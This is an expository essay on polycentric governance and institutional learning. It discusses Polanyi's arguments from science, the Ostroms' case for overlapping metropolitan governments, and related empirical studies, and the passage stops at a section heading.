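# Polycentric governance: whether overlapping centers of decision help institutions learn

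## What a polycentric order is and what it is said to learn

Polycentric governance is government by many centers of decision. A center of decision is a person or body that can make and enforce some decisions without another's permission, such as a city council, a court or an association of fishers that sets its own rules. In a polycentric order, the centers are each partly independent, several of them usually have authority over the same people or places, and they adjust to one another under rules that bind them all. In a monocentric order, by contrast, one center holds final authority over making, enforcing and changing the rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi first used the word "polycentric", mainly to describe science and markets. It entered the study of government about ten years later, through a dispute over American cities and their suburbs.

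In the 1950s, no single government ran a whole metropolitan area. Counties, cities, special districts, and state and federal agencies each governed some part or aspect of it, and their boundaries overlapped. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2010) recalled in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* that many scholars took the number of governments as evidence of chaos. Reformers complained of "too many governments and not enough government". They thought it wasteful for two agencies to do similar work in one place, and they objected that no single body could act on a problem that crossed town lines. They wanted to merge the separate units into one government for the whole region.

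Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, answered the reformers. Vincent Ostrom, Elinor's husband, and Robert Warren were political scientists; Charles Tiebout was an economist. They called the single government that the reformers wanted "Gargantua", a name borrowed from an earlier article by Robert Wood. They expected different services to need organizations of different sizes, since a playground concerns a neighborhood and smog concerns a whole air basin, and they held that nobody could say in advance whether one government or many would do better. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, later restated the complaint that the reformers had inferred waste from duplication without checking whether the agencies really did the same thing for the same people. He pointed out that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the work of the local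 police.

### The definition in parts

The 1961 definition refers to "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". The three authors held that whether the centers also act independently in practice, or form a working system, had to be determined case by case. They counted a set of governments as a system to the extent that its members take each other into account when competing, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a third party to settle their conflicts. The original text calls this third party "central mechanisms", but the version Vincent Ostrom (1991) reprinted thirty years later in *The Meaning of American Federalism* has "mediating mechanisms". This small change bears on the difficult question of how much of a center a polycentric order needs. In a 1961 footnote, the authors had already conceded that competition and collaboration among governments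 can do harm, and that some central decision for the whole area may then be necessary.

A resident of a California suburb might live under four local governments. A city council decides on her parks and street repairs, and a county runs the jail and the health department. An elected board runs the school district, whose boundary crosses the city line, and another elected board runs a water district that covers six cities. Each of these centers of decision is formally independent because its members can set a budget or pass a rule without the consent of the other three. Formally independent centers may not be independent in practice, however. Vincent Ostrom gives the example of the party bosses of the late nineteenth century. A boss who gained command of every office had turned an order that was polycentric on paper into a monocentric one.

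The four bodies also have overlapping jurisdiction, because all of them hold authority over the same household. Four neighboring towns that each did everything for their own residents would be independent but would hardly overlap. The defining sentence of 1961 leaves out overlap, although it was half of what the reformers complained about. Later writers added it. Michael McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, treats overlap as one of two structural features of such an order, the other being the number of separate authorities.

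Mutual adjustment is coordination in which each center acts on its own judgment after seeing what the others have done. Suppose the water board raises the price of outdoor watering during a drought. The city council responds by tearing out the grass on its road medians, though nobody has ordered the water board, the council and the school board to fit their plans together. The school board, which needs its playing fields, pays for a pipe to bring in recycled water and offers the city a share of the water.

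A polycentric order also depends on general rules that bind every center, including the strongest. In the example, these are the state constitution, the election laws and the law of contract, along with courts that can hold the school board to its bargain with the city. In 1972, Vincent Ostrom admitted that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" such rules in their 1961 essay, and he took the missing element from Polanyi. Without it, the definition would fit a country divided among warlords. In *Polycentricity*, Aligica and Tarko (2012) say that anarchy always involves many centers, but they call it polycentric only where people accept a common set of rules and live peacefully under them.

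Some definitions include good results. McGinnis's includes the emergence of a lasting social order that captures economies of scale and protects self-government. He offers this as an ideal and lists six ways in which real cases fall short of it. It is reasonable enough as an ideal but awkward as a definition for testing whether polycentric orders produce those results, because any order that didn't would no longer count as polycentric. The 1961 wording is more useful because it leaves the results open.

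### Monocentric, decentralized and market orders

In 1972, Vincent Ostrom distinguished monocentric from polycentric orders by who has the last word. In a monocentric order, a single office or body has the final monopoly of legitimate force, and with it the power to make, enforce and alter the law, while in a polycentric order nobody has that monopoly. The number of offices is therefore a poor guide to which kind of order exists. If one metropolitan government absorbs the city, the county, the school district and the water district, the water department may keep the same engineers in the same building, even though the last word has moved elsewhere. Ostrom also held that a mainly monocentric order can contain polycentric parts, and vice versa.

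The new metropolitan government may find that its headquarters takes years to approve a sidewalk, so it appoints a local water manager with a separate budget and the power to set rates. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors called this "field" or "area" organization and thought any very large government would have trouble getting it right. To residents, the result may look like the arrangement before the merger. But it is only decentralized, because headquarters can dismiss the manager or cancel a new schedule of water prices that embarrasses it. To stop the old elected board, someone would have had to persuade its voters, a court or the state legislature.

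Independence is a matter of degree, as the mention of the legislature shows. American local governments exist under state law, and a legislature that can rewrite a district's charter can take back much of the district's power. Home rule, the right of a locality to run its own affairs under its own charter, weakens the legislature's control without removing it. A center is probably independent enough for learning if it can try something that more powerful people dislike and keep at it long enough for the results to appear.

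The contrast with a market caused more confusion, partly because critics of the 1961 essay called it a "market model" and some dismissed it for that reason. In the wide sense that goes back to Polanyi, a market is one kind of polycentric order, and Aligica and Tarko list it beside science, the common law and constitutional democracy. Polycentric government is another kind. The resident cannot buy her own portion of mosquito control, because once her neighbors have it she has it too. If payment were voluntary, she could wait for them to pay, so somebody must be able to tax. Competition can enter only afterwards, through the distinction between provision, which is deciding on a public service and paying for it, and production, which is carrying it out. A city council that provides police patrols may hire the county to produce them and look for a better offer next year.

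A polycentric order differs from a market in two ways that affect learning. First, leaving one center for another is harder. A customer can change grocers in an afternoon, but she has to move house to leave a water district. Second, a grocer who misjudges his customers sees it in his accounts, while officials have to find out in some other way whether a rule has worked because, as Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors noted, the condition of a community does not reduce to a single scale such as profit.

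### Cost, power and learning

Those who favor polycentric orders tend to make several claims for them at once. Elinor Ostrom wrote that such systems tend to enhance innovation, learning, adaptation, trustworthiness and cooperation, and to bring about more effective, equitable and sustainable outcomes. All of these claims may be true, but evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that having many governments makes services cheaper, or better for the same money, because each service can be provided at the scale that suits it. A researcher can test this by comparing costs and quality in similar neighborhoods at a single date. McGinnis identifies two drawbacks, the expense of organizing so many bodies and the trouble citizens have working out which official to blame.

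Vincent Ostrom's claim about power is that a constitution binds officials only if other officials whom they do not control can enforce it against them. Thomas Hobbes had held in the seventeenth century that whoever has final authority is the source of the law and so stands above it. Ostrom accepted this as an account of monocentric orders and treated it as a reason to avoid them. His claim could hold even if a polycentric order wasted money and never improved its rules.

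According to Elinor Ostrom, participants in a polycentric order learn over time by using local knowledge, proceeding by trial and error, watching others who do the same, and adopting the strategies that turn out better. A single government can learn too, but she argued that many centers of decision under shared rules learn more readily.

These aims can conflict. A council that tries new rules pays for the ones that fail, so its services may cost more in a given year than those of a neighbor that tries nothing. A veto that stops an official from abusing power also lets a single body block a reform that has succeeded everywhere else. Evidence that small police departments are cheap therefore doesn't show that they learn. The main question is whether polycentric orders learn, and answering it requires a definition of learning that an order could fail to meet.

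### Four steps

Institutional learning is a repeated sequence in which people vary the rules, observe the results, judge them, and then copy, correct or drop the rules accordingly. For example, three water districts in the same drought might try different rules. One pays households to remove their lawns, another charges steeply for use above a basic amount, and the third forbids watering on most days of the week. Each change is a policy experiment, meaning any rule change whose result is uncertain, whether or not anybody planned it as a test. To observe the results, the districts must meter water use and publish the figures. To judge them, somebody must decide whether a saving came from the rule or from a wet spring, and whether it justified the burdens it imposed, given who bore them. Changing the rules counts as learning only after these steps, as when the third district replaces its ban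 with the price schedule or the first caps its payments. The sequence must then repeat, because conditions change and a rule that worked well in one drought may do badly in the next.

A monocentric government could run the same three schemes in three of its own districts, with the advantage that it could order identical measurements everywhere and impose the most successful scheme. But Vincent Ostrom argued that subordinates shade their reports to please their superiors, so the people with the power to change a rule get a distorted picture of its effects. Definitions alone cannot settle how much this distortion offsets the advantages of central design.

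The 1961 essay only briefly discusses how governments learn from each other. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors reasoned that when governments are close together and information about their performance is public, people will compare them, and the comparison will put pressure on the less efficient ones. By 1972 Ostrom wanted a more deliberate way of learning. When one metropolitan region merges its governments and others do not, the merger tests the theory behind it, provided that analysts with rival theories state their predictions and somebody monitors the results. He thought that people waste this opportunity when they treat reform as a war of slogans. Having many centers therefore gives a society differences to study, but studying them takes separate effort and funding.

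Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors, the founders of the learning claim, also describe behavior that is more awkward for it. Local administrators, they write, fear that an open conflict will hand power to some higher authority. So they keep in close touch, agree on professional standards for each service and negotiate their differences in private. The standards narrow the range of what anyone tries, and information about disagreements tends to stay out of sight. Mutual adjustment, the process that holds the order together, therefore works against the first two steps of learning. Ostrom and his co-authors mention this almost in passing, but it deserves more attention because a well-coordinated polycentric order may learn less than one with more open conflict.

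The later steps also have weaknesses. Officials can observe a result and still be unable to judge it. In an example from the same essay, counts of arrests per 10,000 residents mean little unless officials know the conditions in which the police were working. Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one government to another policy diffusion, and it can happen without learning. A council may copy its neighbor's rule without judging it, because the rule is fashionable or because the two councils belong to the same party.

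Each kind of evidence covers only some of these steps. Formal models deal mostly with variation and copying: how many trials a group should run in parallel, how freely its members should imitate each other, and who has a reason to run a trial when others can copy the result without running their own. In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answer beforehand and can watch whether people approach it. Field comparisons of police forces, water suppliers and fisheries offer evidence on how results are observed and judged, but a comparison made at one date cannot show how the rules developed. Studies of states and provinces track copying, and the better ones try to determine whether success caused it. Correction is the hardest step to observe in all of these, and the most informative cases are those in which many centers could have dropped a mistaken rule but kept it.

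## Polanyi's argument from the way science is organized

Polanyi's theory of polycentric order grew out of a quarrel over who should choose scientists' problems. In 1935, Polanyi, then a professor of chemistry at Manchester, visited the Soviet Union, where the Communist theorist Nikolai Bukharin told him that science for its own sake would disappear under socialism because scientists would voluntarily turn to the current Five-Year Plan. Goodman reports in *A Free Society* that Polanyi came to regard this conversation as a turning point. Some British scientists also wanted the government to direct research toward practical needs. Jacobs (1997), in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*, reads Polanyi's first essay on the subject, from 1941, as an answer to them.

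Polanyi made his best-known statement of the argument two decades later, in *The Republic of Science* (1962). To test whether people who do the same kind of work are cooperating, he proposed separating them and seeing whether their total output changes. Women shelling peas in separate rooms would shell as many as before. Scientists cut off from one another would work through the problems that existing knowledge suggested, but research would soon stop because new problems come from other people's results. Polanyi concluded that scientists already coordinate their work without anyone doing it for them. They do this by mutual adjustment, with each reading what the others have found and choosing the next problem accordingly.

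The test shows that scientists depend on one another's results, which a planner could accept. To compare mutual adjustment with central direction, Polanyi imagined a group trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among helpers who work alone achieves almost nothing, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving each helper a duplicate of the whole puzzle helps only a little, since the team will hardly finish faster than its best member would alone. The helpers speed up only when they work on one puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can see what every newly placed piece makes possible. If a director controls every move, the helpers stop looking for openings of their own, and the group can place pieces only as fast as one person can see where they go. Polanyi held that central direction of research would bring science "virtually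 to a standstill" for the same reason.

The strength of Polanyi's jigsaw example depends on what the director does. A director who must approve each piece slows the work, but one who hires the helpers, seats them around one table and then leaves them alone does not, and someone in the example has already done this. The example therefore counts against a center that chooses each step, but much less against one that sets the conditions under which others choose. It also makes judgment easy, because a jigsaw has one correct picture and anyone can see whether a piece fits. Scientists often disagree about whether a result fits, and most of Polanyi's essay is about how they settle those disagreements.

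### Authority without a ruler

According to Polanyi, scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality. Plausibility is how well it fits what scientists already believe. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, reported experiments in which hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave up far more energy than the theory of the time allowed. The physicists Polanyi asked found no fault in the experiments, but none believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. Polanyi thought they had missed nothing by dismissing the results. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to the wider system of theory and the interest of the subject itself, so biology's greater interest can make up for its lower precision. Originality is how much a discovery surprises people who know the field.

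These criteria conflict because plausibility and scientific value favor conformity, while originality favors dissent. Polanyi thought science needed this tension. In his account, a newcomer has to accept most of what the profession teaches to get a hearing, but wins the highest honors by overturning some part of it.

Polanyi argued that roughly the same standard comes to prevail from astronomy to medicine, although each scientist understands only a small part of science and nobody surveys the whole. In his account, the authority that maintains this standard lies "between scientists, not above them". Each can judge the specialties next to his own, and these areas of competence form chains of "overlapping neighbourhoods". An astronomer cannot assess a paper on hormones, but she can assess one on the spectra of gases. The spectroscopist can judge some physical chemistry, the physical chemist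 some biochemistry, and the biochemist the paper on hormones. If standards were much laxer in one field than in the next, people who knew both would notice.

Scientific opinion nonetheless has considerable influence, since it governs appointments, referees' reports, textbooks and grants. Polanyi even held that it makes no difference whether research money comes from a few sources or from many, so long as every source follows scientific opinion. This matters for any claim about learning, because if twenty funders all follow the same opinion, they will all repeat any mistake in it. Having many centers does not prevent this kind of correlated failure, in which several centers fail together because they share a cause. Jacobs also questions how spontaneous Polanyi's science is, and observes that an order can lack a central director and still leave its members little freedom.

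### The Royal Society's lists

Polanyi's main evidence that nobody can usefully plan research from the center was an episode he took part in. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed state money to British universities, sent the Royal Society a memorandum on "The Balanced Development of Science in the United Kingdom". The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, signed it. The committee worried that universities followed fashion in their appointments and left some important subjects without experts. It asked the Society to have its specialist committees list the neglected subjects, and to repeat the survey regularly.

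Polanyi objected in a letter to one of the Society's secretaries. He wrote that a university did best to appoint the most eminent person it could attract, whatever the subject. Manchester had filled its chair of physics this way for thirty years, appointing Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett in turn, and each had brought a specialty that was rare at the time. The committees met anyway. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it so vague and trivial that he refused to support it. Darwin himself called the reports "rather disappointing". After a year the Society sent the universities a circular that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, without explaining how these should fit in with existing work. One of the chemistry committee's recommendations, for a school of analytic chemistry, never reached Polanyi, who was then a professor of chemistry.

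Polanyi treated the Royal Society's failed attempt to identify neglected subjects almost as a law of nature. He wrote that physics rests on statements that certain things are impossible, and that the Society had now supplied one about the planning of science. That conclusion is far too strong, because the Society could compile lists but could not appoint a professor or withhold a grant, so only its advice failed. Polanyi had also opposed the scheme from the start, and he offered no evidence on whether the neglected subjects suffered from neglect. The episode does show that leading specialists could say little that was useful when asked where their own fields had gaps, and a planner with real power would have had to work from the same lists.

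His other example concerns usefulness. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell what practical use the theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any. Seven months later there was one, the atomic bomb. Einstein could hardly have planned for an application that two well-informed people failed to see forty years after his theory appeared. But the bomb came out of a large government project with a fixed goal. Polanyi set aside industrial and government laboratories in a single sentence, so his argument covers academic science but not organizations that choose problems for their own staff, as AI companies now do.

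### How many relations a hierarchy can adjust

Polanyi had earlier tried to use arithmetic to prove something similar about economies. Bíró (2021), in *Michael Polanyi's Critique of Economic Planning*, traces how he moved from criticizing the public emotion behind planning to arguing that planning was administratively unmanageable. He made the second argument in "Planning and Spontaneous Order" (1948) and again in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). It depends on the span of control, the number of relations that an authority can adjust. Bladel's *Against Polanyi-Centrism* reproduces the 1948 passage in which Polanyi claims that an economy of *n* firms needs *n* times more adjustments in a given time than a central authority can make. By his reasoning, putting 100,000 firms under one authority would cut the rate of adjustment, and with it production, to about one part in 100,000.

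*Michael Polanyi's vision of economics* (Festré, 2019) reconstructs the diagrams behind this claim. In one, a leader has three subordinates, each of whom has three more, and so on down. In the other, nine people all deal directly with one another. The two are easier to compare with the same number of firms in each. A pyramid with nine firms at the bottom contains 3 + 9 = 12 relations between a superior and a subordinate. If each of the nine firms instead adjusts to the other eight, there are 9 × 8 = 72 relations.

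| Firms | Relations in the pyramid | Relations if every firm adjusts to every other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 72 | 6 |
| 27 | 39 | 702 | 18 |
| 81 | 120 | 6,480 | 54 |

With three subordinates per superior, the ratio is two-thirds of the number of firms, *n*. With *s* subordinates, it is *n*(*s* − 1)/*s*, which gives 90,000 for ten subordinates and 100,000 firms. Polanyi's "*n* times" is therefore a fair approximation, and he said the exact figure was unimportant. The right-hand count includes each pair of firms twice, once in each direction. Counting each pair once would halve the ratio, but it would still grow with the number of firms.

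The growth comes from assuming that every firm must adjust to every other, which is the weakest part of the argument. A bakery has to respond to its millers, its landlord, its staff and a few rivals, but it can ignore most other firms. If each firm needs to adjust to only eight others, however large the economy becomes, then 27 firms need 216 adjustments against the pyramid's 39, and 81 firms need 648 against 120. The ratio stays near five and a half at any size. Polanyi could reply that a steel shortage eventually affects the bakery too, but it does so through a few price changes, which is why the baker can cope with it. A ministry might use similar summaries.

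Polanyi also assumed that subordinates adjust little among themselves, and that output falls in proportion to the number of adjustments. But factories can run for some time on last month's plan. Soviet industry certainly produced more than a hundred-thousandth of what a market would have, but Polanyi did not count this against his theory. As Goodman recounts, he thought that Soviet planners mostly issued forecasts and told each enterprise to beat its previous target by a few percent, so real central planning had ended in 1921. He may have been right about how Soviet planners worked, but no observation can refute his theory if every planned economy that functions is reclassified as unplanned.

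Computers weaken this argument more than they weaken other arguments against planning. Goodman distinguishes it from the objections of two economists, Ludwig von Mises, who held that planners could not allocate resources rationally without market prices, and Friedrich Hayek, who held that the necessary knowledge exists only in scattered local practices. Polanyi's argument is about the limits of processing, and it applies even to planners who know everything, because they still have too many decisions to make. By his method of counting, 100,000 firms have about ten billion relations among them. No ministry in 1948 could have handled that many, but a modern computer can run through them quickly.

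An example in *The Logic of Liberty* makes the difficulty plainer. Nicholas Gruen reproduces the passage in *Markets as 'causal spread'*, an essay on the Australian blog Club Troppo. Polanyi describes a frame of jointed rods with a weight hanging from it. Calculating all the stresses at once may be beyond anyone, but an engineer can approximate them by adjusting one joint at a time while treating the others as fixed, then repeating the process. Polanyi called this "a perfect paradigm" of independent mutual adjustment. Yet a single clerk or machine can carry it out, so breaking a problem into local steps does not require a separate decision-maker for each step. In a comment below the essay, Paul Frijters makes a similar point about armies and space programs, which also divide up very complex problems.

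The computer still needs accurate figures from people who may have reasons to distort them, a problem that Vincent Ostrom saw in every hierarchy. In research, moreover, the results to which scientists must adjust do not exist until somebody has done the work. Greater computing power therefore weakens the jigsaw argument less than it weakens the arithmetic of 1948.

### When a leading scientist dies

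Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and may then discourage good, unorthodox work or suppress it for a time. He wrote that "these risks have to be taken" because only a strong professional opinion can keep out cranks. He did not estimate the harm from these mistakes or ask whether the discouragement falls on cranks or on capable people.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a leading figure dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. For each paper that a star had led in the last five years of life, an algorithm found the papers closest to it in subject, using keywords and the wording of titles and abstracts but ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. Each cluster counted as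 a subfield, and 3,076 of them lost a star. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 subfields around similar papers by stars who were still alive, matching them on factors such as journal, year, citations and the star's age. They compared how publication changed in the two groups after the death.

The number of papers by the star's former coauthors fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Total output, leaving out the star's own papers, rose by about 5 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. People who had never worked with the star produced roughly 38 percent more papers that ended up in the most-cited 1 percent for their year, with no clear change in the least-cited quarter. Most of these people had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They took up its central questions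 but drew on ideas from outside it.

Few of the stars had held the official powers that Polanyi listed. In the five years before they died, three of the 452 sat on panels that review grants for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous figure. The influx after a star's death was larger where the star had been more eminent. It seems to have been smaller in close-knit subfields and in those where the star's collaborators controlled grants or journals, but these comparisons are correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

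Part of this supports Polanyi. The newcomers came from other fields without anyone's permission, and a profession with overlapping competences could recognize what they had done. But the correction came only after the star died. Polanyi's defense of authority assumes that discipline keeps out an occasional good paper along with a great many bad ones. In these subfields, judging by later citations, the missing papers were disproportionately good. The finding also weakens his claim that an independent scientist has no superior. Nobody gave the outsiders an order, yet they adjusted to the star's presence by working on something else. Mutual adjustment narrowed what people tried, much as it did among the local administrators whom Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors described.

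The study does not show that science as a whole was worse off because of this. It compares subfields and does not estimate the total effect across science, and the outsiders were presumably doing useful work elsewhere in the meantime. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

### From science to government

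Scientists can recover from a mistaken orthodoxy because they are all trying to describe the same world. A measurement that contradicts the orthodoxy does so whoever is in charge, and another laboratory can repeat it. Polanyi relied on this when he wrote that science teaches its orthodoxy as a guide, so that novices can eventually make contact with reality for themselves and find grounds for opposing it. Politics has this check only in part. Three water districts can agree on how much water each saved in a drought and still disagree about whether poor households should have borne the cost, which no further measurement will settle. Polanyi allowed that rivalry would be far more frequent in society at large than in science, but he extended the analogy by using "truth" to mean every kind of excellence that a free society pursues. That assumes the point in dispute, since people disagree about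 what counts as excellence. His analogy is most convincing for questions such as how to find leaks in a water main, where people agree on the aim but are unsure about the means.

Polanyi still applied the idea widely. Jacobs lists the market, the common law, language, the arts, medicine and religious thought among the orders Polanyi described this way. In the common law, for instance, each judge decides a case in light of earlier decisions, and that decision changes what later judges have to consider. Jacobs also finds that between 1941 and 1951 Polanyi never explicitly described a free society as a whole as such an order.

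Goodman describes the state that Polanyi wanted as a supervisory authority that secures the general conditions for other people's independent action. It could also manage total spending, since Polanyi agreed with the economist John Maynard Keynes that governments should fight unemployment. In both roles, the state is a single center outside the polycentric order. Polanyi took the same view of public investment in a 1969 essay that Festré quotes. He argued that if all investors were officials of one government, they could not pursue as many conflicting opinions as private investors do.

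Polanyi came closest to describing a polycentric government in a footnote. He noted that no one can know more than a tiny fraction of the thousands of government departments well, and that a network of people with overlapping competences might compare the departments' claims on public money as scientists compare discoveries in different fields. But these departments only compete for funds. They do not make their own rules for the same residents or check one another's power. Vincent Ostrom later added these features when he applied Polanyi's idea to governments themselves.

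## The Ostroms' argument for overlapping governments

Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren published their 1961 article before Ostrom, as he recalled thirty years later, had discovered Polanyi's writing on polycentric orders in *The Logic of Liberty*. They began with an economic question, how large a government should be, and answered that it depends on what the government supplies.

Clean air and mosquito control are public goods, meaning that a supplier cannot easily exclude anyone from them. A firm that cleaned the air could not charge for it, and a refinery that pollutes the air has little reason to buy filters. The authors borrowed the philosopher John Dewey's idea that all the people who experience such side effects form a "public" with an interest in controlling them. The public for national defense includes everyone in a country and some people outside it.

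The authors compared a local government to a heated house. The family shares the warmth, one more member adds almost nothing to the bill, and outsiders neither benefit nor pay. A town can supply fire protection in the same way if most of the benefit stays within its boundary. To measure that benefit, the authors proposed subtracting the town's actual fire losses from the losses it would suffer with no fire service. The town would still accept some fires, because preventing every one would cost far more than it saved.

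### Four tests for a boundary

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren gave four tests for deciding where a government's boundary should run. One of them, control, requires the boundary to include the events the government must regulate. Pasadena had severe smog but governed only a small part of the area where the smog formed. Southern Californians therefore set up county districts to deal with it, and the state stepped in when even the counties proved too small.

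Efficiency requires a scale at which the service is cheap to produce. For example, a machine that paints center lines on roads may be worth buying only if several small cities share it. Political representation requires giving a say to the people a decision affects, and preferably to no one else. People downstream have no vote in a city that discharges its sewage just below its own boundary. A playground planned by a city of three million has the opposite problem, because many of the voters will never see it. Self-determination means that local citizens decide whether to form a government, usually by petitioning for a new city and voting on the proposal, and then control it.

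These tests often conflict, and the authors observed that American practice usually puts self-determination ahead of the other three. They also thought it impractical to give every public good its own government, since there are too many goods and their publics keep changing. When a boundary no longer fits, officials can redraw it, cooperate with neighboring governments or take the problem to a higher level of government.

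Drawing a boundary that fits the problem well, as the control test recommends, may leave officials with less to learn from. If a single authority governs a whole air basin, nobody can see what a different rule would have done there in the same year. Officials have to compare their basin with another that has different weather and industries.

### Buying services from rivals

The most efficient size for an organization is often larger than the best size for representation. The authors' solution was to separate provision from production, so that a small city could buy services from a larger producer. Their main example was the Lakewood Plan, named after a suburb of Los Angeles that became a city in 1954. Lakewood and the new cities that followed it contracted with Los Angeles County for most of their services. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty, with its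 supporting services, at a stated price. A city could also produce a service itself, hire a neighboring city, or hire a private firm for work such as street sweeping.

The city's chief administrator thus became something like a corporation's buyer, with an interest in finding more suppliers. The authors say this pressure led the county to change how it ran its police, fire, library and street services. They give no figures for the improvement and do not compare the county with one that had no such contracts, so their account explains how competition could work but is weaker evidence of how much it improved services.

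A price per patrol car helps a city compare producers and drop one that disappoints it, but it does not show whether patrols reduce crime, which the city would need to know before buying fewer. The authors also saw that contracting could leave city officials knowing less about their own community, because the people on the streets now worked for someone else. They warned that a county might subsidize its bids with money meant for services that faced no competition. In Los Angeles, a grand jury watched the county's accounts for this. The authors concluded that measuring cost and performance "may become an essential public function" if metropolitan areas continued to rely on many governments.

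### Conflicts between neighbors

Competition works only where a service has little effect on neighboring communities. Suppose that ten cities of equal size share an air basin, and that each could pass a rule that costs its own firms $3 million and brings $10 million in benefits, spread evenly over the basin. A city that acts alone loses $3 million and gains $1 million. If all ten act, each pays $3 million and gains $10 million, but each would do better by leaving action to the other nine. The authors described this problem without numbers, saying that each community excuses its own failure to act by pointing to the failure of the rest.

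They thought neighbors could often solve such problems by agreement, and their best evidence was the water supply of southern California. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct alone, then required adjoining communities to give up their independence to get the water. That provoked enough opposition to block any further project that lacked the communities' consent. The cities then negotiated through the League of California Cities, which offered neutral ground, and formed a joint water district that built an aqueduct from the Colorado River. When cities quarreled over the groundwater they already had, they went to the state courts.

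Negotiation preserved local independence because every participant could refuse a bad bargain. For the same reason, it worked best when costs and benefits were shared evenly, as when fire departments agreed to help one another with large fires. The authors accepted that when costs and benefits were uneven, some governmental body needed jurisdiction over the whole problem and the power to impose sanctions if necessary.

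In a 1972 paper, Vincent Ostrom restated the argument as three conditions for efficiency. Governments must match the scale of the goods they supply, they must cooperate where joint action would benefit them all, and other bodies must be available to settle their conflicts. He did not claim that every polycentric order met these conditions, and most of the paper is about how one could come to meet them and continue to do so.

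### Overloaded chiefs and pleasing reports

Reformers who wanted a single metropolitan government assumed that it would coordinate services through a chain of command. Ostrom replied that this would work without serious losses only if an "Omniscient Observer" gave the orders and perfectly obedient subordinates carried them out. Real chiefs have limited time and knowledge, so they become overloaded and have to rely on slanted reports from their subordinates. If managers at each of five levels pass on four-fifths of the bad news they receive, only about a third of it reaches the top. Ostrom expected chiefs to lose control over the work because of this loss of information.

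When control fails in this way, subordinates may act independently and bargain among themselves. Ostrom noted that this resembles a polycentric order, though it grows out of corruption and nobody has designed rules for it.

In *Vincent Ostrom's Revolutionary Science of Association*, Fotos (2015) finds the same criticism throughout Ostrom's later work. The criticism is that centralized policies depend on three impossible conditions: officials competent at everything, legislators who know everything, and a perfect and uniform system of law. That standard seems too strict. A fire department can be useful even if its chief doesn't know everything, and bargaining among forty suburbs also loses information. Ostrom's argument gives a reason to expect hierarchies to lose more information as they grow, but finding out whether they lose more than overlapping governments do requires comparing the two.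 He wanted such comparisons made, and he cited the early police studies by Elinor Ostrom and her students.

### What it takes for an order to organize itself

Polanyi used "spontaneous" to mean much the same as "polycentric". In 1972 Ostrom asked what would make a government spontaneous, and identified three levels at which people would need reasons to organize themselves.

The first issue is entry and exit, or how organizations form and dissolve. People in a market can set up a firm and close it again, but to form a public body with the power to tax, somebody has to persuade the neighbors. Ostrom called this person a public entrepreneur. He imagined general laws that would let residents form, merge or dissolve districts without asking a legislature for a special favor each time.

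People must also have reasons to enforce the rules they share. Merchants who trade with one another year after year, for example, often set up their own arbitration because disputes cost them money. Finally, people must be able to revise the rules when conditions change. To do this, they need to know what effects a rule tends to have in particular circumstances, and Ostrom admitted that this knowledge would require a reliable political science.

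Free entry lets people try the different arrangements that learning requires, and revising the rules lets them correct mistakes. But revision also requires some learning, because people who cannot tell which rule caused which result will change rules blindly. A polycentric order must therefore help produce the knowledge it depends on. This is possible if people start with a little knowledge and improve on it, but free entry alone is not enough.

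Aligica and Tarko take Vincent Ostrom to mean that deliberate design is compatible with spontaneous order, since people can design particular institutions within a process that nobody designed as a whole. By 1991 Ostrom was uneasy with the word "spontaneous". He pointed out that the American federal union took much deliberate work, and he expected trial and error to produce more failures than successes.

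### How a constitution can bind rulers

Polanyi had kept the state outside the polycentric order, as a single center. Ostrom found a way to include it by drawing on *The Federalist*, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison's essays defending the draft American constitution in 1787 and 1788. The difficulty is that officials enforce the law, so a constitution seems to require them to enforce promises against themselves. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had compared this to a contract that a man makes with himself.

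A constitution can limit officials if it is enforced by independent officials whose powers they cannot take away. Suppose a mayor orders the police to close a newspaper. The publisher can sue before a state judge whom the mayor did not appoint, and may also have a claim in federal court. The mayor cannot abolish the right to publish by ordinance, because amending the constitution requires a separate, more difficult procedure. Ostrom added that citizens must be willing to disobey an order they believe unconstitutional, and to accept punishment if the courts decide against them.

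If a constitution had a single guardian, nobody could enforce it against that guardian. Vincent Ostrom therefore held that several centers of decision must be able to check one another, though he denied that this was enough.

The features of a polycentric order that constrain rulers are different from those that help institutions learn. Manor (2023), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Polycentricity and Democracy*, distinguishes dividing the functions of government from duplicating them. A legislature, a president and a supreme court check one another while doing different jobs, so together they may produce only one water policy for the whole country. Fifty water boards doing the same job produce up to fifty policies to compare. American federalism does both, so it is easy to credit one feature with the other's benefits. Checks help learning only indirectly, by protecting experiments that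 powerful officials dislike.

### The boss

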